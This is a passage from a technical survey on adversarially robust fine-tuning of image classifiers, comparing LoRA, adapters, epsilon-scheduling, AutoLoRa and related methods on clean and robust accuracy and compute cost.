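The remaining datasets differ in how much the features must change. On Caltech-256, all four small updates were more robust than full fine-tuning, by one to four points. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, all four were less robust, and adapters reached only 59.67% clean accuracy, compared with 70.83% for full fine-tuning. Distinguishing similar birds probably takes larger changes to the features than an adapter can easily make.

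The initial head matters more for robustness than the choice among these methods. When all methods started from a head trained by adversarial linear probing (RoLI), full fine-tuning was more robust on average than LoRA, bias tuning and adapters.

Small updates also do not prevent robust overfitting. When Hua and colleagues adversarially trained adapters with a randomly initialized head on Stanford Dogs, the network still overfitted. Starting from a trained head let them use a lower learning rate and reduced the overfitting.

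### Clean fine-tuning of an ordinary backbone

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* covers a different setting, in which neither pretraining nor fine-tuning was adversarial. The experiments compared seven ways of fine-tuning a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 14 million images in 21,843 classes). The methods included Compacter, a more compact form of adapter, and (IA)³, which learns factors that rescale a layer's activations. The attack was PGD-15 with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255 and small enough that even an ordinary network keeps some measurable robustness.

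On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 steps. This pattern appeared with bias tuning, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning. The initial rise may reflect the head learning to classify rather than the features becoming more robust, because an untrained head gets almost every image wrong and robust accuracy therefore starts near zero. The later fall is more informative about the features' robustness because clean accuracy was still rising or steady.

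The study compared whole training runs by recording clean and robust accuracy at many steps and keeping the points that no other point beat on both measures. A larger area under the resulting curve means that a method offers better combinations of clean and robust accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
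| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The paper concludes that bias tuning suits simple tasks and that Compacter, which changes information around the attention layers, suits complex ones. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less so, because bias tuning came within 0.01 of Compacter on all three harder datasets. LoRA and ordinary adapters, which also act around the attention layers, even did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256.

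In a simple linear model from the same paper, training more weights lets a classifier combine more features that are each only weakly related to the class, which makes it easier to attack. The measured areas, however, do not consistently rise or fall with the number of trained parameters. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning did worse than bias tuning, LoRA and adapters but better than Compacter, (IA)³ and linear probing, all of which train far fewer parameters.

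Linear probing was among the weakest methods here, but it usually preserved the most robustness when Hua and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data. These results are compatible because an ordinary backbone has little robustness to preserve, so freezing it mainly limits clean accuracy. The table's ranking is therefore a poor guide for fine-tuning a robust backbone.

### Raising the perturbation budget gradually

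If the pretrained backbone is not robust, the model must acquire robustness during fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* uses full fine-tuning to examine why this often fails. At a fixed budget of 4/255, the networks learned almost nothing about the new task for many epochs. Validation accuracy on clean images first passed 5% at around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Stanford Cars (196 car models) and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). Training lasted 50 epochs, and final accuracy was lower where the delay was longer. LoRA's failure on Caltech-256 may be an extreme case of the same problem.

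The proposed remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with clean fine-tuning and then raises the budget linearly to its target ε_g. The budget in epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, T₁ was 12 and T₂ was 37. With a target of 4/255, the budget is zero for about the first quarter of training, reaches 2/255 halfway through the ramp, and stays at 4/255 for about the last quarter.

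The following results are for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a target of 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten steps of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack.

| Backbone and budget | FGVC-Aircraft (%) | Caltech-256 (%) | Stanford Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.60 / 4.50 | 83.27 / 61.54 | 69.60 / 43.20 |
| Ordinary, scheduled | 78.40 / 38.00 | 89.41 / 61.45 | 88.90 / 57.70 |
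| Robust, fixed | 78.30 / 62.00 | 85.20 / 67.11 | 86.10 / 68.40 |
| Robust, scheduled | 80.20 / 49.70 | 87.92 / 66.89 | 88.40 / 63.90 |

On the aircraft dataset, scheduling raised clean accuracy from a useless level to 78.40%. Across six ordinary backbones and five datasets, it raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations at both 4/255 and 8/255. It raised robust accuracy in 21 combinations at 4/255 and in nearly all at 8/255. The exceptions were mostly easier tasks on which a fixed budget already worked.

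Robust backbones still gave clearly better robustness. On the aircraft dataset, the robust ConvNeXt trained with a fixed perturbation budget matched the clean accuracy of the ordinary one trained with the schedule, and its robust accuracy was 24 points higher. Using the schedule on a robust backbone raised clean accuracy by two or three points but lowered robust accuracy, by as much as 12 points on the aircraft dataset. The schedule mainly suits ordinary backbones, because it starts with a period of clean fine-tuning that gives a robust network time to lose its inherited robustness.

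The paper also introduces expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\,d\varepsilon$$

Scheduling improved this average for every ordinary backbone. The average suits a user who expects many weakly attacked or unaltered inputs, but it can rise when only clean accuracy improves. Accuracy at the full budget is more relevant for someone who needs protection against the strongest allowed attack.

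The gradual increase matters as well as the clean start. When the budget jumped from zero to its target, validation accuracy usually collapsed and did not recover. Increasing the budget throughout training, with no clean phase, worked almost as well as the main schedule. The experiments do not show whether the schedule would help LoRA, but LoRA is an obvious candidate because it failed on Caltech-256.

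### Adversarial LoRA from ordinary weights

Several LoRA methods aim to make ordinary transformers robust without updating all their weights. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, compared ordinarily and adversarially trained transformers and found that the scale and shift parameters of layer normalization differed most. Their method therefore adds a trainable layer normalization (LN) to each LoRA module:

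$$h=W_0x+BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x)$$

They also apply LoRA to more of the network, including the layer that turns patches into tokens and the classification head. One disadvantage is that the user cannot merge the update into W₀ after training, which ordinary LoRA allows.

*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combines four adversarial training losses, including the standard one and TRADES. Its method, HyperAT, uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. For each batch, HyperAT picks one of the losses at random, and the hypernetwork generates LoRA weights specific to that loss. After training, HyperAT averages the four sets of LoRA weights. HyperAT also appears to start from ordinary backbones, since the paper mentions no robust pretraining.

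Both studies adversarially fine-tuned a ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues (%) | Lv and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.83 / 48.26 | 87.22 / 48.55 |
| LoRA | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.87 / 47.25 |
| FullLoRA | 87.16 / 46.97 | 87.62 / 47.14 |
| HyperAT | not tested | 85.54 / 50.29 |

In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, FullLoRA was more robust than LoRA on every dataset, with a lead of about three points under AutoAttack on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, over half of the 1.8-point gain came from applying LoRA to more of the network, and the rest came from the added normalization. FullLoRA still had lower AutoAttack accuracy than full fine-tuning on every dataset. Lv and colleagues found that FullLoRA beat LoRA by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but had no advantage under AutoAttack, so its benefit over a well-tuned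 LoRA is uncertain.

HyperAT beat full fine-tuning, but it trained with four losses, while the full fine-tuning in the table used one. Full fine-tuning with the best of those four losses scored only about one point below HyperAT under AutoAttack. With only two losses, HyperAT scored 48.21%, slightly below full fine-tuning with the standard loss. The advantage therefore seems to come from combining losses, not from training fewer parameters. HyperAT trains 18.26 million parameters, almost four times as many as Yuan and colleagues' FullLoRA.

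These results are compatible with Hua and colleagues' finding that small updates need a robust backbone, since LoRA also worked fairly well from ordinary weights in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The other datasets in these two studies were CIFAR-100 and ImageNet or subsets of it, so neither tested the harder case of a small dataset with many unfamiliar classes. Training fewer parameters did not reduce the computation needed for each attack, which still has to run through the whole network. FullLoRA trained about 5% of the parameters but took 75% as long as full fine-tuning.

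AutoLoRa, by contrast, starts from a robust backbone and uses a LoRA branch to separate clean training from adversarial training.

### Few-shot adaptation of CLIP

Two methods from 2025 apply adversarial LoRA to CLIP with only a few training images per class. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of phrases that name each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no new head and avoids the problem of random head weights. Both methods start from CLIP weights produced by ordinary pretraining.

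Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, add LoRA to all the weight matrices in CLIP's image and text encoders. Their algorithm, AdvCLIP-LoRA, alternates between updating a perturbation to raise the loss and updating the LoRA matrices A and B to lower it. They prove that the algorithm converges to a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat if the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. Real networks may not satisfy that condition, and the result does not bound the final robust accuracy.

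With four images per class on ImageNet, ordinary LoRA reached 71.52% accuracy on clean images and 5.12% under PGD attack, while the strongest setting of AdvCLIP-LoRA reached 65.93% and 45.07%. One image per class was not enough on some datasets. On Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, using that setting with one image per class lowered clean accuracy from 92.14% to 66.37% and raised PGD accuracy only from 17.21% to 22.92%.

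Some of the robust accuracies look too high. With four images per class on Oxford Pets, Ghiasvand and colleagues report 71.70% under FGSM but 82.02% under PGD. PGD is the stronger attack, so it should lower accuracy more at the same budget. Either the budgets or other settings differed, or gradient masking made the multi-step PGD attack less effective. AutoAttack could help distinguish these explanations.

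Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, raises the strength of the attack during training, as epsilon-scheduling does, but keeps the budget fixed and controls how thoroughly the attack uses it. For an attacked image x′ and its original x, the control measure is

$$c(x')=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot\nabla_x L(x')$$

The quantity c estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed constant. At the clean image the second term is zero, so c is large unless the gradient is small. If every pixel has moved by ε in the direction of its gradient, the two terms cancel and c is zero. PGD stops when c falls below a threshold. The threshold starts high and decreases during training, so early attacks stop after few steps and later ones run longer.

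With four images per class, LoRA training against fixed-strength PGD failed on two of four datasets. Clean accuracy fell to 4.80% on Oxford Pets and 1.14% on UCF101, a set of human actions taken from videos. DAC-LoRA, which increases attack strength gradually, reached 81.98% and 71.85% clean accuracy on the same datasets, and 44.45% and 37.75% under PGD. Epsilon-scheduling prevented the same kind of failure in full fine-tuning, which suggests that gradually increasing attack strength can help LoRA too. But DAC-LoRA also adds a term that keeps clean and attacked features similar, so the schedule may not account for the whole difference.

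The paper gives a test budget of 8/255 for its main comparison, but the robust accuracies match those it lists elsewhere for 2/255. In that second set of results, networks trained and tested at 8/255 had robust accuracies of 27.45% on Oxford Pets and 26.38% on UCF101. Umrajkar's results for LoRA trained on clean images are identical to Ghiasvand and colleagues' on three of the four datasets, so they may come from that paper and from a different attack. The comparison with fixed-strength PGD is more useful, because a clean accuracy of 1.14% is a failure regardless of the attack settings.

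## Separating the clean and adversarial objectives

Adversarial fine-tuning often has two objectives, which are to classify clean images correctly and to keep predictions stable under attack. Most methods train the same weights for both. AutoLoRa and several later methods give each objective its own weights, teacher or copy of the network, because the two objectives may otherwise interfere with each other.

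### The TRADES-type loss

*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2024) starts from a TRADES-type loss, in which the clean objective is the cross-entropy on clean images. The adversarial objective, weighted by β, is the divergence between the predictions for the clean image x and the attacked image x̃. It does not depend on the label, so it is zero whenever the two predictions are identical, even if both are wrong. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Raising β from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.51% to 49.88%.

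The two terms in this loss partly conflict. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy term pushes the 0.9 up, but the divergence term shrinks if either the 0.4 rises or the 0.9 falls.

### Gradient conflict

Xu and colleagues measured the conflict as the cosine similarity between the two objectives' gradients with respect to the backbone's weights, g_c for the clean objective and g_a for the adversarial one:

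$$\cos(g_c,g_a)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_a}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|}$$

The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a small learning rate η, a step on the combined loss changes the clean loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\|g_c\|^2+\beta\,g_c\cdot g_a\right)$$

If both gradients have length 1 and their similarity is −0.5, then with β = 1 the clean loss falls half as fast as it would without the adversarial objective, and with β = 6 it rises. The effect on the clean loss depends on β and the lengths of the gradients as well as their similarity.

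Xu and colleagues found mostly negative similarities on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and DTD, a set of texture photographs. On DTD, the similarities ranged from roughly −0.55 to −0.3. TWINS, which uses two sets of batch-normalization statistics, had higher similarity and slightly higher robust accuracy than plain fine-tuning with the TRADES-type loss. Xu and colleagues inferred that removing the conflict would improve robustness further.

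### How AutoLoRa works

AutoLoRa adds a low-rank branch BA, of the kind used in LoRA, to the weights θ₁ of a robust backbone. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass the clean images through the backbone plus the branch, with weights θ₁ + BA. Gradients from this pass do not reach θ₁.
2. Attack the images with PGD-10 at 8/255 and pass the results through the backbone alone.
3. Train the backbone to predict the correct labels on the attacked images and to match the branch's predictions on the clean ones.

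With f for the backbone alone and f_b for the backbone plus the branch, both followed by the same head, the loss is

$$\lambda_1 L_{CE}(f_b(x),y)+(1-\lambda_1)L_{CE}(f(\tilde{x}),y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}),f_b(x)\big)$$

The branch acts as a teacher by predicting soft labels for clean images, which give a probability for every class instead of a single correct answer. The backbone learns about clean images from these labels without receiving the clean loss's gradient. The user discards the branch after training, so the final network is no larger or slower than the original.

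AutoLoRa updates every weight of the backbone, so despite its name it is not parameter-efficient fine-tuning. At the default rank of 8, the branch adds 4.87% more weights. The separation is incomplete because both passes use the same head, which still receives gradients from both objectives.

### Automatic schedules

The loss weights depend on S, the share of clean training images that the branch classifies correctly:

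$$\lambda_1=1-S,\qquad \lambda_2=6S$$

When S is 0.1, the clean loss has a weight of 0.9, the labelled loss on attacked images 0.1 and the divergence 0.6. When S reaches 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4, so training starts with the easier clean task. In a 2023 preprint, Xu and colleagues also justified the schedule by arguing that the soft labels are better once the branch is accurate, and should then get more weight. Epsilon-scheduling also starts with clean images, and it lowered the robustness of robust backbones. AutoLoRa may avoid that harm because its early clean training changes the branch and head, not the backbone.

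The learning rate starts at 0.01. Every few epochs, the trainer checks robust accuracy on a validation set of 5% of the training images. The rate halves if robust accuracy has not risen in 75% of the epochs since the last check, or if neither the rate nor the best robust accuracy has changed. After each halving, training resumes from the most robust weights so far. The rule is adapted from the step-size control in AutoAttack.

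### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 backbones adversarially pretrained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255.

| New task | ResNet-18, TWINS (%) | ResNet-18, AutoLoRa (%) | ResNet-50, TWINS (%) | ResNet-50, AutoLoRa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.27 / 47.89 | 84.20 / 48.95 | 86.50 / 51.73 | 86.93 / 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 / 25.45 | 62.10 / 27.48 | 65.52 / 28.37 | 66.20 / 29.50 |
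| DTD | 49.07 / 20.87 | 48.72 / 21.91 | 54.22 / 23.88 | 53.35 / 25.59 |
| Stanford Dogs | 48.73 / 9.35 | 48.57 / 10.75 | 63.64 / 14.41 | 62.33 / 17.44 |
| CUB-200 | 51.62 / 15.95 | 51.00 / 16.62 | 63.58 / 23.71 | 62.78 / 24.40 |
| Caltech-256 | 65.22 / 38.23 | 64.16 / 39.00 | 69.41 / 42.27 | 69.85 / 42.63 |

AutoLoRa had higher AutoAttack accuracy than TWINS on all six datasets with both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, by an average of 1.2 points with each backbone. With ResNet-50, the gain ranged from 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.03 on Stanford Dogs, whose test images the backbone had probably seen in pretraining. Without Stanford Dogs, the average gain is 0.8 points. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of TWINS on all six datasets with ResNet-18, by an average of 0.7 points, and on three of the six with ResNet-50. Compared with plain TRADES-type fine-tuning, AutoLoRa raised both clean and AutoAttack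 accuracy by about two points on average.

The table reports the TRADES version of TWINS, which favours robustness over clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' main version, with a ResNet-50 also pretrained at 4/255, had higher clean accuracy than AutoLoRa on all five datasets that both studies used, by an average of 4.8 points. AutoLoRa's AutoAttack accuracy was 1.8 points higher on average, although it was 1.1 points lower on Caltech-256.

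AutoLoRa's clearest practical advantage is that it needs less tuning. Xu and colleagues replaced its automatic learning rate with a conventional schedule and tried three initial learning rates on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. AutoLoRa's AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 27.2% and 27.5%. With plain TRADES-type fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 18.3% to 24.1%, and with TWINS it fell from 25.45% to 1.00% at the highest rate, which is no better than random guessing. Giving TWINS the automatic learning rate did not make it more robust on any of the four datasets tested, so the learning-rate rule probably does not explain AutoLoRa's gains.

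AutoLoRa still depends on some settings, such as rank. Its PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.27% at rank 8 but 52.7% at ranks 2 and 4, slightly below the 53.04% of TWINS. The preprint's title called the method "parameter-free", a phrase the published title omits.

### Choosing the checkpoint on test images

Although Xu and colleagues had a validation set, they reported each method's results at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test images. This inflates the results, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Successive checkpoints misclassify many of the same test images, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It is also likely to be smaller for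 AutoAttack accuracy, which they did not use to select checkpoints.

All the methods received this advantage, but those whose accuracy fluctuates more from epoch to epoch have more to gain from it, which may have favoured the less stable baselines over AutoLoRa. The attack used to select checkpoints can matter too. On Stanford Dogs with ResNet-50, AutoLoRa led TWINS by only 0.34 points under PGD-10 but by 3.03 under AutoAttack. Selecting by PGD-10 may have picked a TWINS checkpoint that was unusually good at resisting that attack alone.

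Xu and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and AutoLoRa's gains in AutoAttack accuracy over TWINS were statistically significant in all 12 comparisons. These tests account for variation between runs but not for selection on the test set. AutoLoRa's lead is consistent enough to be credible, but the absolute accuracies are probably a little too high.

Ye and colleagues later chose checkpoints the same way, by PGD accuracy on the test set. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports results for both the best and the final checkpoint, which at least shows readers how much the choice matters. Choosing checkpoints on held-out validation images, as Rice and colleagues recommend, would avoid the problem.

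### Whether gradient conflict reduces robustness

The evidence that gradient conflict causes lower robustness is weak. Xu and colleagues compared TWINS with plain fine-tuning and found that the method with lower gradient similarity was also less robust, but the two methods differ in other ways too. They also report similarities of about 0.5 to 0.9 for AutoLoRa, but these are between its two adversarial terms. Both terms train the network on the same attacked image, so their gradients should be similar.

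AutoLoRa also changes several things at once. Besides the branch, it adds a labelled loss on attacked images and varies the loss weights during training. Xu and colleagues do not report an experiment that isolates the effect of the branch, which would require keeping the same loss and schedules but passing the clean images through the backbone itself.

ExGrad provides more direct evidence, though for training from scratch. Each step combines the gradient on clean images with two gradients on attacked images, one computed after a harmful change to the weights. The three coefficients add up to 1, and some can be negative. When Ye and colleagues lowered the clean gradient's coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2, PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.53% to 57.40%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.91% to 81.17%. The clean gradient seems to reduce robustness, but lowering its coefficient also raised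 the total weight of the adversarial gradients from 0.9 to 1.2. The gain also may not hold under stronger attacks. In the full method, a setting that raised PGD-20 accuracy by 2.5 points over the baseline lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.4 points.

Better soft labels could also explain AutoLoRa's results. In *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, a work in progress from February 2026, Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo adversarially fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without labels. For attacked images, they compared using the network's own predictions on the clean images as the target, as in TRADES, with using those of a fixed, ordinary teacher. The teacher supplied the target for clean images in both cases.

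| β | Own predictions, clean / PGD-20 (%) | Fixed teacher, clean / PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79.06 / 45.50 | 88.22 / 46.39 |
| 12 | 66.65 / 39.32 | 87.89 / 47.47 |

The fixed teacher gave much higher clean accuracy, even though both objectives trained the same weights. With a fixed target, the network cannot reduce the adversarial term by becoming less confident on clean images. AutoLoRa may benefit similarly, because its soft labels come from the branch. The comparison used no new classes, no robust backbone and no AutoAttack, so it only suggests this explanation.

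### Later methods that separate the objectives

Much of the related work from 2025 and 2026 trains networks from scratch or starts from ordinary backbones, so it does not directly test AutoLoRa's setting. *LORE* (2025) confirms that simply adding a clean objective can work badly. In its experiments, adversarially fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder with a penalty on changes to its clean features gave a poor trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

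One alternative is a separate teacher for each objective. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that a clean-trained network can help adversarial training by making the task easier or by providing correct guidance. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, an ordinary teacher supplies soft labels for clean images and a robust teacher supplies them for attacked ones. For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, adding the ordinary teacher raised clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.08%, while AutoAttack accuracy changed from 51.81% to 51.69%. When students were much smaller than the teachers, adding the ordinary teacher reduced robustness. The method gives each objective its own targets, but gradients from both still update all the student's weights. The choice of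 robust teacher also matters, because some that Lee and Chung tested left students less robust than TRADES training without a teacher.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* separates the objectives by branch, as AutoLoRa does, but keeps its three branches at test time. If m is the highest class probability that a branch predicts, the branch's vote has a weight proportional to

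$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

If the highest probability is 0.9 in one branch and 0.5 in the other two, the confident branch gets about 75% of the weight. This weighting works if attacks make the clean branch less confident while the adversarially trained branch stays confident. An attacker with access to the whole system could try to make the clean branch confidently wrong. AutoLoRa avoids this weakness by discarding its branch.

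*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, each with its own learning rate, and merges them by keeping a running average of their weights. Late in training, both copies periodically restart from that average, which keeps them close enough to merge. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 89.09% clean and 46.07% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for standard adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and an attack budget of 4/255, the gains were 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 in AutoAttack accuracy.

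The copies may need to stay close to each other. Lv and colleagues merged LoRA modules that they had trained independently with different adversarial losses, and the result was worse than with HyperAT, which generates all its modules from one shared network. Generalist++'s two copies could both start from the same robust backbone, but Wang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so the benefit for fine-tuning is unknown.

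## Clean accuracy and compute compared across methods

The compute needed to fine-tune a robust backbone varies by a factor of more than a thousand, mainly because some methods attack every training image in every epoch and others attack none. Differences in accuracy are smaller, and they are harder to compare because each study used its own backbone, attack and baseline.

### Counting passes

A simple unit of compute is the pass, in which an image goes forward through the network and a gradient comes back. Ordinary training takes one pass per image in each epoch. Each step of an attack takes one more, because it needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. With n images, E epochs and a k-step attack, adversarial training therefore takes

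$$n\,E\,(k+1)$$

passes. The Stanford Dogs experiments of Xu and colleagues make a realistic example, with 12,000 training images, 60 epochs and PGD-10:

- A clean linear probe with stored features sends each image forward through the backbone once, which takes 12,000 forward passes. Training the head on the stored features adds almost nothing.
- Clean full fine-tuning takes 12,000 × 60 = 720,000 passes.
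- Adversarial fine-tuning takes 11 times as many, or 7.92 million.

With random augmentation, features cannot be stored and reused, so a clean probe needs 720,000 forward passes. Replacing PGD-10 with the one-step FGSM attack cuts adversarial fine-tuning to 1.44 million passes. Training with FGSM can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists one-step attacks but not stronger ones. However, Zhao and Bagchi found FGSM stable in fine-tuning, even without extra regularisation.

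Checking robustness during training by attacking 600 held-out images with PGD-10 after every epoch adds 360,000 passes in total. That is about 5% of the passes needed for adversarial fine-tuning, but half of those needed for clean full fine-tuning.

The count leaves out adversarial pretraining, which users avoid by downloading a robust backbone. One epoch of pretraining on ImageNet's 1.28 million images with a three-step attack takes 5.1 million passes, about two thirds of the adversarial fine-tuning run in the example. Users can't skip this step with methods that require special pretraining, such as CARTL's feature distance minimization. Pass counts are also comparable only on the same backbone, because a pass through a larger network takes more computation.

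### Why small updates save little time

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes about 3. An attack step doesn't require weight gradients, so it can take as little as 2.

With PGD-10, full fine-tuning takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units of compute per image in each epoch. LoRA and adapters skip most of the weight gradients in the final training pass, so they take about 22 units, or 4% less. An adversarial linear probe takes about 21 because it needs no backward pass through the backbone after the attack. None of these methods shortens the attack, because the gradient has to pass through every layer to reach the pixels.

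LoRA saves more compute if the training code computes weight gradients during the attack and then discards them. Full fine-tuning then takes 33 units of compute, while LoRA still takes about 22. This may explain why FullLoRA took only 75% as long as full fine-tuning. Users who see a large speed-up from LoRA could probably speed up full fine-tuning too by not computing those gradients.

LoRA needs less memory and storage than full fine-tuning. Training with the AdamW optimizer requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight. At four bytes per number, these take about 1 GB for the 86 million weights of ViT-B, compared with 7 MB for a rank-16 LoRA update. Each new task adds a 344 MB network with full fine-tuning, but only about 2.4 MB plus the head with LoRA. Activation memory does not shrink in the same way, because the attack still needs the activations of all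 the layers.

### Hyperparameter search and training times

Searching for good settings can take far more compute than the final training run. Hua and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates and weight decays for every method and dataset. For full fine-tuning from a random head, the grid had 16 combinations, which would raise the 7.92 million passes in the example to 127 million if every run finished. RoLI, which trains the head adversarially before the backbone, needs a search for each stage. With 16 combinations for the head and 24 for the full network, the total would be about 317 million passes.

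Skipping the hyperparameter search can substantially reduce robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tried four values of weight decay, and AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 44.67% to 48.46% for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and from 47.19% to 51.65% for TWINS. At two of the four values, the difference between the methods was much smaller than either method's range.

AutoLoRa sets its learning rate and loss weights automatically, so a single run of about 8.64 million passes can replace the grid search. This saves much more compute than any difference between AutoLoRa and TWINS in a single run. The learning-rate rule also seems to work outside AutoLoRa. When Xu and colleagues used it for TWINS in place of the tuned schedule, removing one dimension of the grid, PGD-10 accuracy fell by only 0.04 to 1.31 points on four datasets.

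Fewer papers report measured times than pass counts. Hua and colleagues timed four fine-tuning methods on Stanford Dogs, each with four ways of initialising the head, and plotted the times on a scale from 400 to 800 minutes on one GPU. RoLI was considerably slower than starting from a random head, but starting from a clean probe or logistic regression added little time.

The difference estimated from unit counts is similar. With the PGD-7 attack used in those experiments, full fine-tuning takes 17 units per image in each epoch and the adversarial probe takes 15. If both stages run for the same number of epochs, RoLI takes about 1.9 times as long as full fine-tuning alone. Training the head with FGSM instead, which worked slightly better in Zhao and Bagchi's tests on Stanford Dogs, would cut the two-stage total from 16 passes per image to 10.

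### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the same robust backbones with and without attacks, so their results give a fairly direct estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost by adding attacks. For a Swin transformer with all weights trained, adding attacks during fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.5 on Caltech-256, but raised accuracy under PGD-10 by 58 and 49 points, respectively.

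Clean accuracy often drops more when the backbone was not pretrained for robustness. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* compares clean and adversarial fine-tuning of such Swin and ViT backbones on five datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by at least 10% in every case, and even at 1/255 it lowered it by as much as 14%.

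Clean fine-tuning avoids the compute needed to generate attacks, but a robust backbone can give lower clean accuracy than an ordinary one. With frozen ImageNet backbones, Shafahi and colleagues measured a 4.0-point difference on CIFAR-100, about twice that on CIFAR-10.

Whether training on attacks is worth the compute depends heavily on the task. On Caltech-256, Hua and colleagues' full fine-tuning with RoLI used up to 640 passes per image (two stages of 40 epochs, with eight passes per epoch), whereas a clean linear probe with stored features uses one forward pass. RoLI was about eight points more robust than the probe but had slightly lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the frozen features suit the task less well, RoLI was 39 points more robust than the clean probe and had 3.9 points higher clean accuracy.

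### The methods side by side

The table applies the 12,000-image example to each method and gives the change in accuracy against a baseline from the same study. Extra memory is the memory needed beyond full fine-tuning. Results from Shafahi and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues, who developed CARTL, are for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. The other rows use ImageNet backbones and average over the datasets available for each comparison. They exclude Stanford Dogs because the backbones were probably trained on its test images.

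| Method and source | Attacks | What is trained | Passes (millions) | Extra memory | Baseline | Change in clean / robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean linear probe, Shafahi and colleagues | No | Head | 0.012, forward only | 98 MB of stored features | Clean fine-tuning | −17.0 / +17.1 |
| Feature penalty, Shafahi and colleagues | No | Head, then all weights | At most 0.72 | 98 MB of stored features | Clean fine-tuning | −9.7 / +17.0 |
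| Frozen batch-normalization statistics and affine parameters, Chen and colleagues | No | Last 8 blocks | 0.72 | None | Last 8 blocks, neither frozen | −0.3 / +4.2 |
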